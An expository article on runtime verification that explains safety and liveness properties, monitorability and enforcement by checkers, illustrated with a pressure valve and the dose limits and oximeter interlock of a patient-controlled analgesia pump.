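# Safety and liveness properties of physical commands, and which of them a runtime checker can enforce

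## Safety, liveness and what a monitor can decide

A runtime checker for physical commands is a small program or circuit between a controller and an actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into motion, heat, flow or current. The controller may be a thermostat, an autopilot or a person at a console. The checker compares each command with a written requirement before the actuator acts on it. A checker can be much simpler than the controller, which makes it easier to get right. But it has only a record of what has happened so far, and some requirements cannot be decided from any such record.

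Computer scientists have worked out which requirements a monitor can decide, mostly for concurrent programs rather than valves and motors, in a field called runtime verification. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart distinguish it from model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model in advance. Runtime verification checks only the execution under way, and it works on a black box for which nobody has a model. That suits an actuator whose controller is too complicated to analyse or belongs to someone else.

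For example, a motorised valve on a water pipe accepts two commands from its controller, open and close. A gauge reports the pressure in the pipe, and a clock ticks once a second. The requirement is that the valve never opens when the pressure is above 5 bar, and that it eventually closes.

### Traces and properties

A trace is the sequence of events that a checker could record, which here are commands, gauge readings and clock ticks. Traces in this theory are normally infinite. A machine that receives finitely many commands still has an infinite trace, because the clock keeps ticking after the last one. For a program that halts, Alpern and Schneider (1985) repeat the final state forever in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a set of allowed traces, and a trace satisfies the property if it belongs to the set.

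The valve requirement must be made more precise before it defines a set of traces. Let "opens above 5 bar" mean that an open command occurs while the latest gauge reading exceeds 5 bar, and let "eventually closes" mean that at least one close command occurs somewhere in the trace. Another engineer might take "eventually closes" to mean that a close command follows every open command. The choice between these two meanings determines whether a monitor is useful.

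A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". An enforcer is a monitor that can also block, replace, delay or insert commands so that the property holds.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for properties of programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must eventually happen. Robert Floyd had earlier shown how to prove that an ordinary program can stop only with a correct answer, and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader classes of properties. He took the two words from Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent systems, though he acknowledges in a later note on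 the paper that their formal meanings there are very different.

"Something will not happen" is a slogan and not yet a definition. Alpern and Schneider turned both slogans into formulas. Write S* for the finite sequences of events, S^ω for the infinite ones, and σ_i for the first i events of a trace σ. A property P is a safety property if

`∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S^ω: σ_i β ∉ P)`

The formula means that if a trace violates P, the violation is already certain after some finite number of events i, because no continuation β of the first i events satisfies P. Those first i events are called a bad prefix. A trace that breaks the first half of the valve requirement contains an open command at a pressure such as 6 bar. The record up to and including that command is a bad prefix, because nothing the controller does afterwards can undo the violation. The formula requires only that the "bad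 thing" be irremediable and discrete, meaning that it happens at an identifiable moment.

P is a liveness property if

`∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ P`

If P is a liveness property, every finite sequence α has some continuation that satisfies P. Even if the valve has stood open for a year, a close command may still come tomorrow. The "good thing" need not be a single event. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is a process that makes progress infinitely often, which cannot be completed at any particular moment.

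Alpern and Schneider argue that liveness should not be defined any more broadly than this. If a proposed liveness property failed the definition, some finite sequence α would have no satisfying continuation. α would then be a bad thing that the property rules out, so the property would be at least partly a safety property. They also consider narrower definitions. One of these, "absolute liveness", requires that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it when any finite sequence is added to the front. The property "a close command follows every open command" fails this test, because a trace of nothing but clock ticks satisfies it, but the same ticks after an open command do not. Since this property clearly looks like a liveness property, they keep the broader definition, while conceding that nobody can prove a formula correct for notions as loose as good and bad things.

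Whether a property is classed as safety or liveness doesn't depend on how dangerous a violation would be. "A close command comes within 60 seconds of every open command" is a safety property because a clock tick past the sixtieth second with no close command completes a bad prefix. Without the deadline, the requirement is a liveness property, even if a delay in closing floods the basement.

### Every property splits in two

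The valve requirement is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because it has bad prefixes, and it is not a safety property because a valve that never closes violates it without producing a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The same argument can be made using only bad prefixes.

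1. Let C be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. Every trace in P belongs to C, since a trace that begins with a bad prefix cannot satisfy P. And C is a safety property: a trace outside C has a bad prefix, and all continuations of that prefix lie outside C too.
2. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside C.
3. A trace in both C and L is not outside C, so it must be in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both. Hence P = C ∩ L.
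4. It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is in L. If none is, α is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L. Either way α has a continuation in L.

For the valve, C is "no open command above 5 bar", as expected. Any record without such a command can continue with one close command and then ticks for ever, which satisfies the whole requirement, so the only bad prefixes are those that contain an open command above 5 bar. The liveness part, L, is "at least one close command occurs, or an open command above 5 bar occurs". C already excludes the second case, so an engineer would drop it and write "at least one close command occurs". Both versions of L have the same intersection with C, so the split is not unique.

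A less quoted theorem in the same paper shows why the choice of split matters. If there are at least two kinds of event, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Let the first contain every trace that is in P or ends in clock ticks for ever, and the second every trace that is in P or ends in close commands for ever. No trace ends both ways, so their intersection is P. Now let P be "no open command above 5 bar", give each half to its own monitor, and suppose the valve opens at 9 bar. Each monitor still reports "undecided", because some continuation would satisfy its own half, although no continuation satisfies both. The C of the proof avoids this problem because it is the smallest safety property that contains P, so every bad prefix of P is also a bad prefix of C.

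### Three verdicts

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi define a good prefix, the counterpart of a bad prefix, as a finite sequence whose every infinite continuation satisfies the property. Bauer and colleagues base their three verdicts on these two kinds of prefix. A monitor reports "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good one, and "undecided" on anything else. They write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and translate each formula into a finite-state machine that reports a verdict at the earliest event that justifies it. A "violated" or "satisfied" verdict is permanent because extending a bad or good prefix never changes which kind it is.

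Guarantee properties, which many authors call co-safety properties, are the ones that a monitor can always confirm when they hold. They are the complements of the safety properties, and each trace that satisfies one has a good prefix. For example, "at least one close command occurs" is a guarantee property, and a monitor can confirm it at the first close command. It is also a liveness property, so monitors have some use for liveness, contrary to a common remark. A monitor can never report that a trace has violated a liveness property, but it can sometimes report that a trace has satisfied one.

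Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, point out that guarantee would have been another reasonable way to formalise Lamport's "something must happen". They also use it to derive Alpern and Schneider's decomposition theorem. Within any property P, the traces that have a good prefix form the largest guarantee property that P contains. The remaining traces form what they call a morbidity property, the complement of a liveness property, which no finite sequence can confirm. Every property is therefore the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property, and taking complements gives the theorem. They formalised all of this in more than 2,900 lines checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

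For the valve requirement, the monitor initially reports "undecided". An open command at 6 bar changes the report permanently to "violated". If no such command comes, the report stays "undecided" forever. The monitor never reports "satisfied", even after a close command, because a forbidden opening could still follow.

Suppose two valves both open properly at 3 bar. One closes an hour later and never moves again, while the other stays open forever. The first satisfies the requirement and the second violates it, yet both monitors output "undecided" forever. Bauer and colleagues make the same observation about a different formula. An endless run without a verdict satisfies a pure safety property, so a long quiet period is mildly reassuring to whoever runs the machine, but that reassurance is unjustified for properties that combine safety and liveness.

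A monitor also cannot always work out the verdict on a compound requirement from the verdicts on its parts. An example is "at some time the gauge reads above 5 bar, or at some time it does not". Every trace satisfies this requirement, so the right verdict is "satisfied" before the first event, although each half alone is still undecided. Two undecided halves joined by "or" are usually undecided as a whole, so no table of verdicts can be right in both cases. Bauer and colleagues concluded that verdicts could not be defined piece by piece. Amjad and colleagues show that they can be, if one combines sets of prefixes instead of single verdicts.

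### Why "every request is eventually answered" never gets a verdict

On the second reading of "eventually closes", a close command follows every open command. This has the same form as a common requirement in computing, that every request is eventually answered. In LTL, that requirement is written □(r ⇒ ◇a), which means that whenever there is a request r, there is eventually an answer a.

Let u be any finite record. If u is followed by requests for ever and no answers, the result violates the property. If u is followed by answers for ever and no further requests, the result satisfies it, since the first answer deals with whatever was outstanding. So u is neither bad nor good, and because u was arbitrary, the same is true of every finite record. For the valve, one more open command followed by endless ticks is enough to violate the property, and one close command followed by endless ticks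 is enough to satisfy it. The monitor therefore always reports "undecided". Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, notes that a monitor would need an infinite sequence of observations to establish that some request is never answered.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite sequence ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Once the record is ugly, further monitoring is useless because it can never produce a verdict. For the request property, every finite sequence is ugly, including the empty one. An undecided sequence is not necessarily ugly. For example, the valve requirement in its first reading is undecided after a quiet start, but an open command at 6 bar would still produce a verdict.

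Bauer and colleagues tried their construction on a public collection of 447 specifications that Matthew Dwyer and others had assembled from real projects. Of these, 108 were labelled LTL and 97 were usable formulas. Of the 97, 43 (the paper elsewhere gives 44) were hopeless from the start, because the resulting monitor had a single state and reported "undecided" whatever happened. None of the other monitors had an ugly state, so no other requirement in the sample could become hopeless later. The share of hopeless cases would probably be lower for actuators. The formulas in the collection describe system designs, where requirements without deadlines are normal, whereas a specification for a valve or a pump tends to include numerical limits.

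One response, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, is to replace "undecided" with two provisional verdicts, "possibly true" and "possibly false", according to whether the property would hold if the trace stopped there. This works reasonably well for the request property, which is "possibly false" while a request is waiting and "possibly true" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues object that for other properties the provisional verdict is close to arbitrary. Their example is a steadily flashing light that is required to be on infinitely often. The verdict changes each time the light turns on or off, even though the light meets the requirement. For the valve, "possibly false" would mean only that nobody has closed it since it was last opened. An operator may want that on a display, but it does not predict whether a close command will come.

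### What counts as monitorable

The literature has several competing definitions of "monitorable", the word for properties worth monitoring. Under the most permissive definition, a property is weakly monitorable if at least one finite sequence is good or bad. Bauer and colleagues use a stricter definition: a property is monitorable only if it has no ugly prefix, so that a definite verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. From here on, "monitorable" without a qualifier has this stricter meaning.

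For the valve, the requirement "the first event is a passed self-test, or close commands occur infinitely often" is weakly monitorable but not monitorable. If the self-test passes first, the monitor reports "satisfied" at once. If anything else comes first, the requirement holds only if close commands occur infinitely often, so the monitor can never reach a verdict. Weak monitorability can also be lost when requirements are combined. A second requirement, "the first event is not a passed self-test, or close commands occur infinitely often", is weakly monitorable too, but the two together are equivalent to "close commands occur infinitely often", which never gets a verdict. Monitorability is preserved under "and", "or" and "not", so an engineer can combine any finite number of monitorable requirements without losing it. An infinite number can lose it, because "at least n close commands occur"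 is monitorable for each n, but all of these together require infinitely many close commands.

Amjad and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy and give counterexamples that separate most of its levels. The narrowest class contains the strongly monitorable properties, for which a monitor reaches a verdict on every trace after finitely many events. These are exactly the properties that are both safety and guarantee properties. Next come safety properties and guarantee properties, then their finite combinations, then the monitorable properties, and finally the weakly monitorable ones. The table lists some valve requirements in that order.

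| Requirement on the valve | Kind | Definite verdicts a monitor can reach | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first event is a close command | safety and guarantee | either, after one event | yes, strongly |
| No open command above 5 bar | safety | violated | yes |
| At least one close command | guarantee and liveness | satisfied | yes |
| No open command above 5 bar, and at least one close command | neither safety nor liveness | violated | yes |
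| The first event is a passed self-test, or infinitely many close commands | liveness | satisfied, after the first event or never | weakly |
| A close command follows every open command | liveness | none | no |

Even the stricter definition lets in some odd cases, because the verdict that remains possible may be one that nobody expects or wants. One counterexample in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* adds an escape clause to a property with no useful monitor. For the valve, the result might be "close commands occur infinitely often, or somebody presses the manual release". Any record can continue with a press of the release, which makes it good, so there are no ugly prefixes and the property is monitorable. But the monitor still gives no verdict unless somebody presses the release.

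There is also no quick way to tell from a formula's shape whether it is monitorable. Bauer's 2010 paper proves that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, whether the property is given as an LTL formula or an automaton. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives the same result for automata, but for LTL formulas it gives only a PSPACE lower bound and a much higher upper bound. The theoretical complexity hardly matters for the short requirements typical of a single actuator. A tool builds the monitor and looks for a state from which no verdict is reachable.

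The disagreement over definitions has led to mistakes. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues begin *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) by complaining that the field has no generally accepted notion of monitorability. Their first example, that failure never occurs and success is eventually reached, has the same form as the valve requirement. It is monitorable under the definition usually attributed to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, but not under several others, which admit only safety properties or some of them. The attribution is doubtful because Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability after a given finite sequence, and left open whether the condition must hold after every sequence or only after some. Most later authors chose "every", which gives the strict notion, but Aceto and colleagues think the original intention was closer to "some", which gives the weak one.

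They also found an error in a widely cited paper by Yliès Falcone and others, which claims that the properties monitorable under its definition are exactly the union of the safety and guarantee properties. The property "the trace is finite" satisfies that definition but is neither a safety property nor a guarantee property. Amjad and colleagues agree that the claim is false.

Aceto and colleagues propose stating what a given monitor guarantees instead of arguing over the word "monitorable". Every monitor must be sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong. Beyond that, it may reach a verdict on some trace, always keep a verdict reachable, catch every violation, or catch every violation and every satisfaction. This scale is more useful for a checker in front of an actuator, because the operator cares whether the checker can miss a violation. Only safety properties have monitors that catch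 every violation. The valve requirement is monitorable by the strict definition, but its monitor misses every violation in which the valve stays open for ever.

Their results assume that runs may be finite as well as infinite. Under that assumption, a complete monitor, one that detects every violation and every satisfaction, exists only for two trivial properties, the one that allows everything and the one that allows nothing. This is because the empty trace counts as a whole run, so the monitor must give a verdict before any event occurs, and it cannot change that verdict later. If all traces are infinite, the property "the first event is a close command" does have a complete monitor. A checker with its own clock is closer to the infinite case, since another tick always comes unless the power is cut.

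### Preventing a violation, and what the record leaves out

Everything so far concerns detection. A monitor reports a violation only after the last event of the bad prefix has happened, which may be too late to be useful with a physical machine. An enforcer has to act before that event, and whether it can do so depends on the kind of event.

For "no open command above 5 bar", the shortest bad prefix always ends in an open command, and open commands pass through the checker. The checker can therefore add the command to the record provisionally, test whether the longer record would be a bad prefix, and withhold the command if so. The simplest enforcers stop the whole machine at that point. "The valve *is* never open above 5 bar" is also a safety property, and a monitor detects its violations just as promptly, but the shortest bad prefix may now end in a gauge reading. For example, the valve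 may have opened properly at 3 bar before the pressure rose, which leaves no command to withhold. A checker can observe a gauge reading, like a clock tick, but cannot prevent it. To keep this property true, the enforcer must close the valve earlier, perhaps at 4 bar. Whether 4 bar is early enough depends on how fast the pressure can rise and how fast the valve can move, and the record contains neither number.

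An enforcer can also guarantee some properties whose violation a monitor cannot detect. No monitor can report that the valve has failed to close eventually, but an enforcer that can insert commands can send a close command at any time, which satisfies the liveness half of the requirement. This is one of several ways to deal with liveness, but its drawback is that the valve may close while the controller still requires it to be open.

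Sending a close command, however, does not guarantee that the valve closes. Some requirements are command properties, which depend only on what commands were sent and when. "No more than six open commands in any hour" is one, and a checker with a clock can decide it. Others are outcome properties, which concern what happens physically and depend on more than the commands. "Water above 5 bar never passes the valve" is an outcome property. The requirement used above, no open command while the latest reading exceeds 5 bar, falls between the two. It depends on the gauge readings as well as the commands, but a checker can still evaluate it from the record. It is a stand-in for the outcome that people actually want. Obeying it secures that outcome if the valve starts out shut, the gauge is accurate, the reading is fresh, the valve moves at once when told to and at no other time, and the pressure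 never rises above 5 bar while the valve is open. If a gear is stripped, the valve may fail to close, but the record is the same as if it had closed, so no computation on the record can determine which happened.

Bollig's lecture notes make this precise by dropping two assumptions of the classical theory, that the monitor observes every event and that the system might do anything next. Instead, some events are invisible, and a model of the system lists the traces that can occur. A verdict is definite if it holds for all traces in the model that match the observations. If the model contains a faulty trace and a sound one that look the same forever, no monitor can determine whether the fault occurred. If every fault eventually leaves a visible sign, a monitor can deduce it. For example, suppose a flow meter sits downstream of a valve, and the model includes the rule that a valve stuck open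 always shows up there as flow after a close command. A checker can then report the stuck valve without observing it directly. There may be no bound on the delay, however. In one of Bollig's examples, every fault eventually comes to light, but the system may look normal for any finite time first.

With a model, a monitor can reach verdicts on some requirements that would otherwise always stay undecided. A property is undecided while some continuations satisfy it and others violate it, and a model rules out some continuations. Suppose the outcome property is that the valve physically closes after every opening, and the model includes the rule that a jammed valve stays jammed. A reliable jam signal while the valve is open then makes a violation certain after finitely many events. The verdict is only as sound as that rule, and would be wrong if a fitter freed the valve and it then closed.

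## Dose limits on an infusion pump

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump delivers a painkiller such as morphine into a patient's vein, often after surgery. A nurse programs the basal rate, which is a slow continuous flow, and the size of the bolus, an extra dose the patient requests by pressing a button. Too much of an opioid like morphine slows breathing and can stop it, so the pump limits what it delivers however often somebody presses the button. According to *PCA Overdose*, on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, the pump ignores further presses during a lockout period, usually 5 to 10 minutes, and some models also cap the total dose over a longer interval.

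These limits are properties of commands, but the danger they are meant to prevent is an outcome, and the pump needs other information to detect it. *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), a specification for an openly published pump design, has separate cases for "Bolus Request Too Soon" and "ICE-Detected Hazard". ICE is the integrated clinical environment, a network that links the devices around a patient.

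### Three limits and the memory they need

Suppose a bolus may contain at most 1 mg, at least 8 minutes must pass between boluses, and the patient may receive at most 6 mg in any hour. These numbers are invented. Assume for now that the basal flow is off.

The checker needs no memory to enforce the 1 mg cap, because the command includes the dose. To enforce the lockout, it needs the time of the last bolus. For the hourly limit, if every bolus counts as 1 mg, the checker can allow a new one only if the sixth most recent came at least 60 minutes ago. Otherwise the new bolus would be the seventh in less than an hour. The table shows an example with a patient who presses the button often.

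| Minute of request | Minutes since last bolus | Minutes since sixth most recent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | none yet | passes |
| 5 | 5 | none yet | refused, lockout |
| 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 | 8 each time | none yet | all pass |
| 48 | 8 | 48 | refused, hourly limit |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | passes |
| 68 | 8 | 60 | passes |

A counter that resets on the hour needs to store only one number, but it enforces a weaker limit. Boluses every 8 minutes from 12:12 to 12:52 use up the allowance of six. The counter resets at 1:00, so it allows two more at 1:00 and 1:08, for a total of 8 mg in 56 minutes.

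Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), writes checkers like this one as lists of guarded commands. Each has a condition on the next event and the stored variables, and an update to make if the condition holds. The pump's three limits become:

```
state:  a1, ..., a6 = seconds since the latest, ..., sixth latest bolus
start:  all six equal 3600

clock tick                    →  add 1 to each age, but never go above 3600
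bolus of at most 1 mg,
  with a1 ≥ 480 and a6 ≥ 3600 →  (a1, ..., a6) := (0, a1, ..., a5)
```

A bolus that meets no condition has no transition, so the checker rejects it. Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. This one has about 2 × 10²¹ combinations of ages, too many to draw as a diagram, but each age fits in 12 bits and all six fit in nine bytes. A programmer would probably use a ring buffer with six timestamps and a pointer to the oldest. Each new bolus would overwrite the oldest timestamp. If boluses vary in size, the checker must store their sizes too. The lockout keeps that list short, since at most seven earlier boluses can be less than an hour old.

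The starting values assume that the patient has had no recent bolus, which may be false if a power cut has erased the memory. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) models a PCA pump that loses track of doses when its battery runs out, and requires it to give no drug after a power failure. The modelled pump met this requirement under the normal nursing routine, but not if somebody unexpectedly unplugged it. A checker with volatile memory could instead restart with all six ages at zero, as if the patient had just received six boluses, and refuse everything for an hour.

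### What a checker that can only halt can enforce

Schneider's paper is about computer security. He asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a system's steps and terminates the system when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way, and so does a checker that cuts the power to a pump motor. His traces may be finite, because a terminated system takes no further steps. Any policy that such a mechanism enforces must meet three conditions, where P̂ is the test that the mechanism applies to a single trace:

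1. The policy holds for a system exactly when every possible trace σ of the system passes P̂(σ). The mechanism sees one trace and cannot compare it with others that might have happened.
2. If a finite trace τ fails, every continuation fails: `¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P̂(τσ)`.
3. If a trace fails, one of its finite beginnings already fails: `¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P̂(σ_i)`.

Condition 1 makes the policy a property. Condition 2 holds because the mechanism cannot base its decisions on future events. Suppose the policy requires a bolus after every valid request. A trace that ends just after a request violates this policy, although one more bolus would have satisfied it. If the checker allows the request and the pump then breaks down, the trace violates the policy, and halting the pump would not have delivered the bolus. Condition 3 holds because the checker must reject a trace at some particular moment.

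Together, the conditions describe safety properties. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that fails and that no continuation can make pass. Halting can only cut a trace short, so it cannot supply the further events that a liveness property may require.

A halting checker cannot enforce every safety property. It cannot enforce a deadline, for example, because time keeps passing after the system stops. Memory is another obstacle, because some safety properties need an automaton with infinitely many states, which Schneider allows. His example is the requirement that a program variable always equal the sum of its earlier values. The pump rule "never more boluses than button presses so far" also needs infinitely many states, because the number of unanswered presses can grow without limit.

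Schneider thought this would rarely matter in practice, because real systems' policies need little storage. The button-press example supports that view. A checker with a 16-bit counter that stops at 65,535 may undercount the unanswered presses and refuse a bolus that the rule allows, but it never allows one that the rule forbids. It enforces a slightly stronger property than the rule, which is enough because ruling out more traces never violates a safety property.

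A pump that never delivers anything satisfies every upper limit on the dose. In *Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* (2010), King, Arney and colleagues mention biomedical engineers who hold that the only safe device is one that nobody takes out of its box. King and colleagues reply that the patients need pain relief, which no upper limit on the dose requires the pump to deliver.

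Real pumps ignore a button press that comes too early, and cutting the power in response would be absurd. Schneider also considers this milder response, in which the mechanism reports the error and the system takes a different step. Allowing it as an alternative to termination doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies, and it works only where an acceptable next step exists. With boluses alone, one always exists because the pump can wait without delivering a dose.

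Several checkers in series enforce all their policies at once, so a manufacturer could build the cap, the lockout and the hourly limit as separate circuits. If the checkers drop commands instead of halting, their order matters slightly, because an hourly checker placed ahead of the lockout checker counts some boluses that the lockout checker then drops. This makes the hourly checker too strict but never too lax.

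### Safety as a rule about the past

The pump's limits all have the form "whenever a bolus occurs, the record so far meets some condition". Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proves that every safety property can take a similar form, which he calls "always past". For a condition P on finite records, □P is the set of traces whose every finite beginning satisfies P. The lockout and the hourly limit together are

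`□(bolus now → no other bolus in the last 8 minutes, and at most five others in the last 60)`

where a bolus exactly 8 or 60 minutes old no longer counts.

The equivalence follows from the definition of a bad prefix. Given a safety property, let P be "this record is not a bad prefix". A trace then satisfies the property exactly when all its finite prefixes satisfy P. Conversely, for any condition P on records, a record that fails P is a bad prefix for □P, so □P is a safety property.

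P may still be impossible to compute. For any set S of whole numbers, the requirement that the number of clock ticks before the first bolus not be in S is a safety property, because any violation is evident at the first bolus. To enforce it, the checker must decide whether a given number is in S, and for some sets no program can do that. Roşu uses a reduction of this kind to show that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard. He also shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. There are only as many programs and formulas as whole numbers, so most safety properties have no monitor and no written description. Schneider avoids the problem by requiring the conditions in his automata to be computable. The dose limits are among the easiest such conditions to compute, since they only compare ages with constants.

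### When the dose grows by itself

While the basal flow is on, drug reaches the patient without any new command. The pump design in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) starts with basal delivery and can also deliver a clinician-requested bolus over many minutes. A limit on the total dose is still a safety property, but a clock tick may now complete a bad prefix, and the checker cannot prevent a clock tick.

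Suppose the basal rate is 1.5 mg an hour, or 0.025 mg a minute, and the 6 mg limit includes it. The pump starts at minute 0 and gives boluses at minutes 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32. After the fifth bolus the total is 5.8 mg, within the limit. With no further commands, the basal flow brings the total to 6 mg at minute 40, and the total then stays above the limit until the first bolus drops out of the one-hour window at minute 60. A checker that tests the limit only when a command arrives would miss this violation.

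The checker can keep the dose within the limit in two ways. It can stop the motor by minute 40, which leaves the patient without basal flow for 20 minutes, or it can refuse the fifth bolus at minute 32, because five boluses plus an hour of basal flow come to 6.5 mg, which exceeds the limit. Which option is better is a medical question.

A motor also takes time to stop. Let D be the dose in the current window, r the flow rate, τ the time between checks, δ the time the motor takes to stop, and L the limit. If the checker lets the motor run, its next chance to intervene comes τ later, and the flow ends δ after that. It should therefore let the motor run only while

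`D + r(τ + δ) ≤ L`

If the checker runs every second and the motor stops within 2 seconds, the basal flow needs a margin of about 0.001 mg. A 1 mg bolus delivered over one minute needs a margin of 0.05 mg, so the checker must order a stop at 5.95 mg to keep the dose within the 6 mg limit.

Roşu calls a set of finite records persistent if every record in it can continue without leaving the set. A record that shows a running motor and 5.99 mg during a bolus is still within the limit, but every continuation exceeds it because the motor cannot stop in time. Roşu shows that every safety property over finite records contains a largest persistent subset. For the pump, this is the set of records from which the motor can still stop in time, and the checker has to keep the pump's record inside it.

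The checker needs only bounded memory, because it can store one total dose for the current minute and one for each of the previous 60. These totals always cover at least the last hour and overestimate its dose by at most one minute's worth. The stopping time δ is not in the record of commands, so somebody has to measure it on the machine, and the guarantee fails if the motor later becomes slower.

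### Whether the patient keeps breathing

People care most that the drug never stops the patient breathing, but a checker cannot determine this from the command record, even if the record describes the motor perfectly. King and colleagues describe pumps programmed for a concentration of 1 mg per millilitre when the bag held 10 mg per millilitre. In the example above, the checker would record 6 mg an hour while the patient received 60. They also describe "PCA by proxy", in which a visitor or nurse presses the button. Normally, a patient who is too sedated cannot press it, which helps prevent an overdose, but the pump records the same press whoever makes it.

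The same sequence of doses may be harmless to one patient and dangerous to another. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (2026) lists advanced age, obesity, untreated sleep apnoea, and kidney or liver disease among the factors that raise the risk of slowed breathing. King and colleagues report rates of respiratory depression with patient-controlled analgesia between 0.3% and 6%, depending on the patients and the definition.

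One remedy is to give the checker a sensor. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures heart rate and oxygen saturation (SpO₂), the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an interlock that uses these readings. The patient's possible states are divided into a safe region, an alarming region and a critical region that the patient must never enter, and the controller stops the infusion as soon as the readings enter the alarming region. That region must be wide enough to leave time to stop the pump before the patient reaches the critical region, but if it is too wide, false alarms interrupt the pain relief.

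A model of the patient is used to calculate how much time there is to stop the pump. Its equations describe how the infusion rate changes the drug concentration in the blood, and each parameter has a range so that the model covers many patients. Vital signs are assumed to depend linearly on the concentration, which is an acknowledged simplification. The model gives t_crit, the shortest time in which any patient within those ranges could pass from the start of the alarming region to the critical one. The last step is to check that the whole loop always stops the pump in less time than t_crit.

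Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, slides on the same project, give worst-case delays:

| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | 1 |
| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor, the computer that decides | 0.2 |
| Pump receives and processes the command | 0.1 |
| Pump stops | 2 |
| Drug takes effect in the patient | 10 |
| Total | 13.8 |

Their condition is that this total must not exceed t_crit. In their simplest patient model, saturation falls towards a floor C_min along the curve `SpO₂ = C_min + A·e^(−αt)`. If H₁ is the alarm threshold and H₂ the critical one, solving for the two crossing times and subtracting gives

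`t_crit = (1/α) · ln((H₁ − C_min) / (H₂ − C_min))`

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the alarm threshold is 94% and the critical threshold is 90%. For a patient whose saturation would level off at 80%, the interlock is fast enough if the time constant 1/α is at least 41 seconds. If it would level off at 60%, the time constant must be at least 110 seconds. The guarantee depends on how fast and how far saturation can fall in the worst patient the model includes, and it does not cover patients outside the modelled range.

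The ten seconds allowed for the drug to take effect look too short. King and colleagues state that respiratory depression peaks 5 to 10 minutes after an intravenous dose. If a bolus went in a minute before the alarm, much of its effect is still to come. Stopping the motor doesn't remove the drug already in the body, so even a loop that stops the pump in a few seconds may act too late. A sound interlock would have to account for that drug as well as the delay in the equipment.

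The researchers checked their design with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. They verified, among other requirements, a safety property that the patient never enters the critical region, and a requirement that the pump eventually stops whenever the patient enters the alarming region. The second has the same form as "every request is eventually answered", which a monitor can never confirm or refute. A model checker can determine whether the model satisfies this requirement, but the result doesn't apply to a real pump that behaves differently from the model.

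Equipment failures are another problem. Arney, Pajic and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, found that a simple controller from the literature was unsafe under certain failures, while a more complex one was safe. One danger is that the network loses the command to stop. Mangharam and Pappas propose that the controller instead send permission to run for a limited time, so that the pump stops when the permission expires. In King and colleagues' prototype, each permission, or "ticket", lasted one second. "The motor runs only if a ticket arrived within the last second" is a safety property that the pump can enforce with one timestamp, like the lockout, and the pump can stop without receiving a message. The patient model is still needed to determine how long a ticket can safely last.

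Feng, King and colleagues (2014), in *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems*, argue that even a wrong ticket cannot make an overdose worse than it would be with the pump alone. If the pump handles tickets correctly, a ticket can only interrupt an infusion, not start one or increase its rate. The argument assumes that staff behave as they did without the interlock. Feng and colleagues separately list the hazard that nurses who trust the interlock may check the patient less often or treat more aggressively.

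The controller also needs a rule for which readings justify stopping the pump. King and colleagues tried three on the prototype, which combined a real oximeter with a simulated patient, pump and breathing monitor. The oximeter published readings twice a second. Under the first rule, the controller withheld tickets when any vital sign left its range. Under the second, it also withheld them when a device raised an alarm. Under the third, it withheld them only when both monitors showed a problem at once, so that an oximeter clip falling off a finger would not cut off the pain relief. But this rule also keeps the pump running if only one monitor detects that the patient is in trouble.

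Even an accurate oximeter may warn too late. Lee and colleagues note that saturation can fall only after harm has begun, and that capnography, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide, detects the problem much sooner but is more expensive and invasive. Extra oxygen makes the oximeter even less informative. *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients* (2023) warns that extra oxygen, which policy at the study hospital required for everyone on PCA, may have masked low saturation. The experts surveyed in *Defining, Evaluating, and Managing Postoperative Respiratory Depression* (2026) recommended combining continuous oximetry, capnography and regular clinical assessment.

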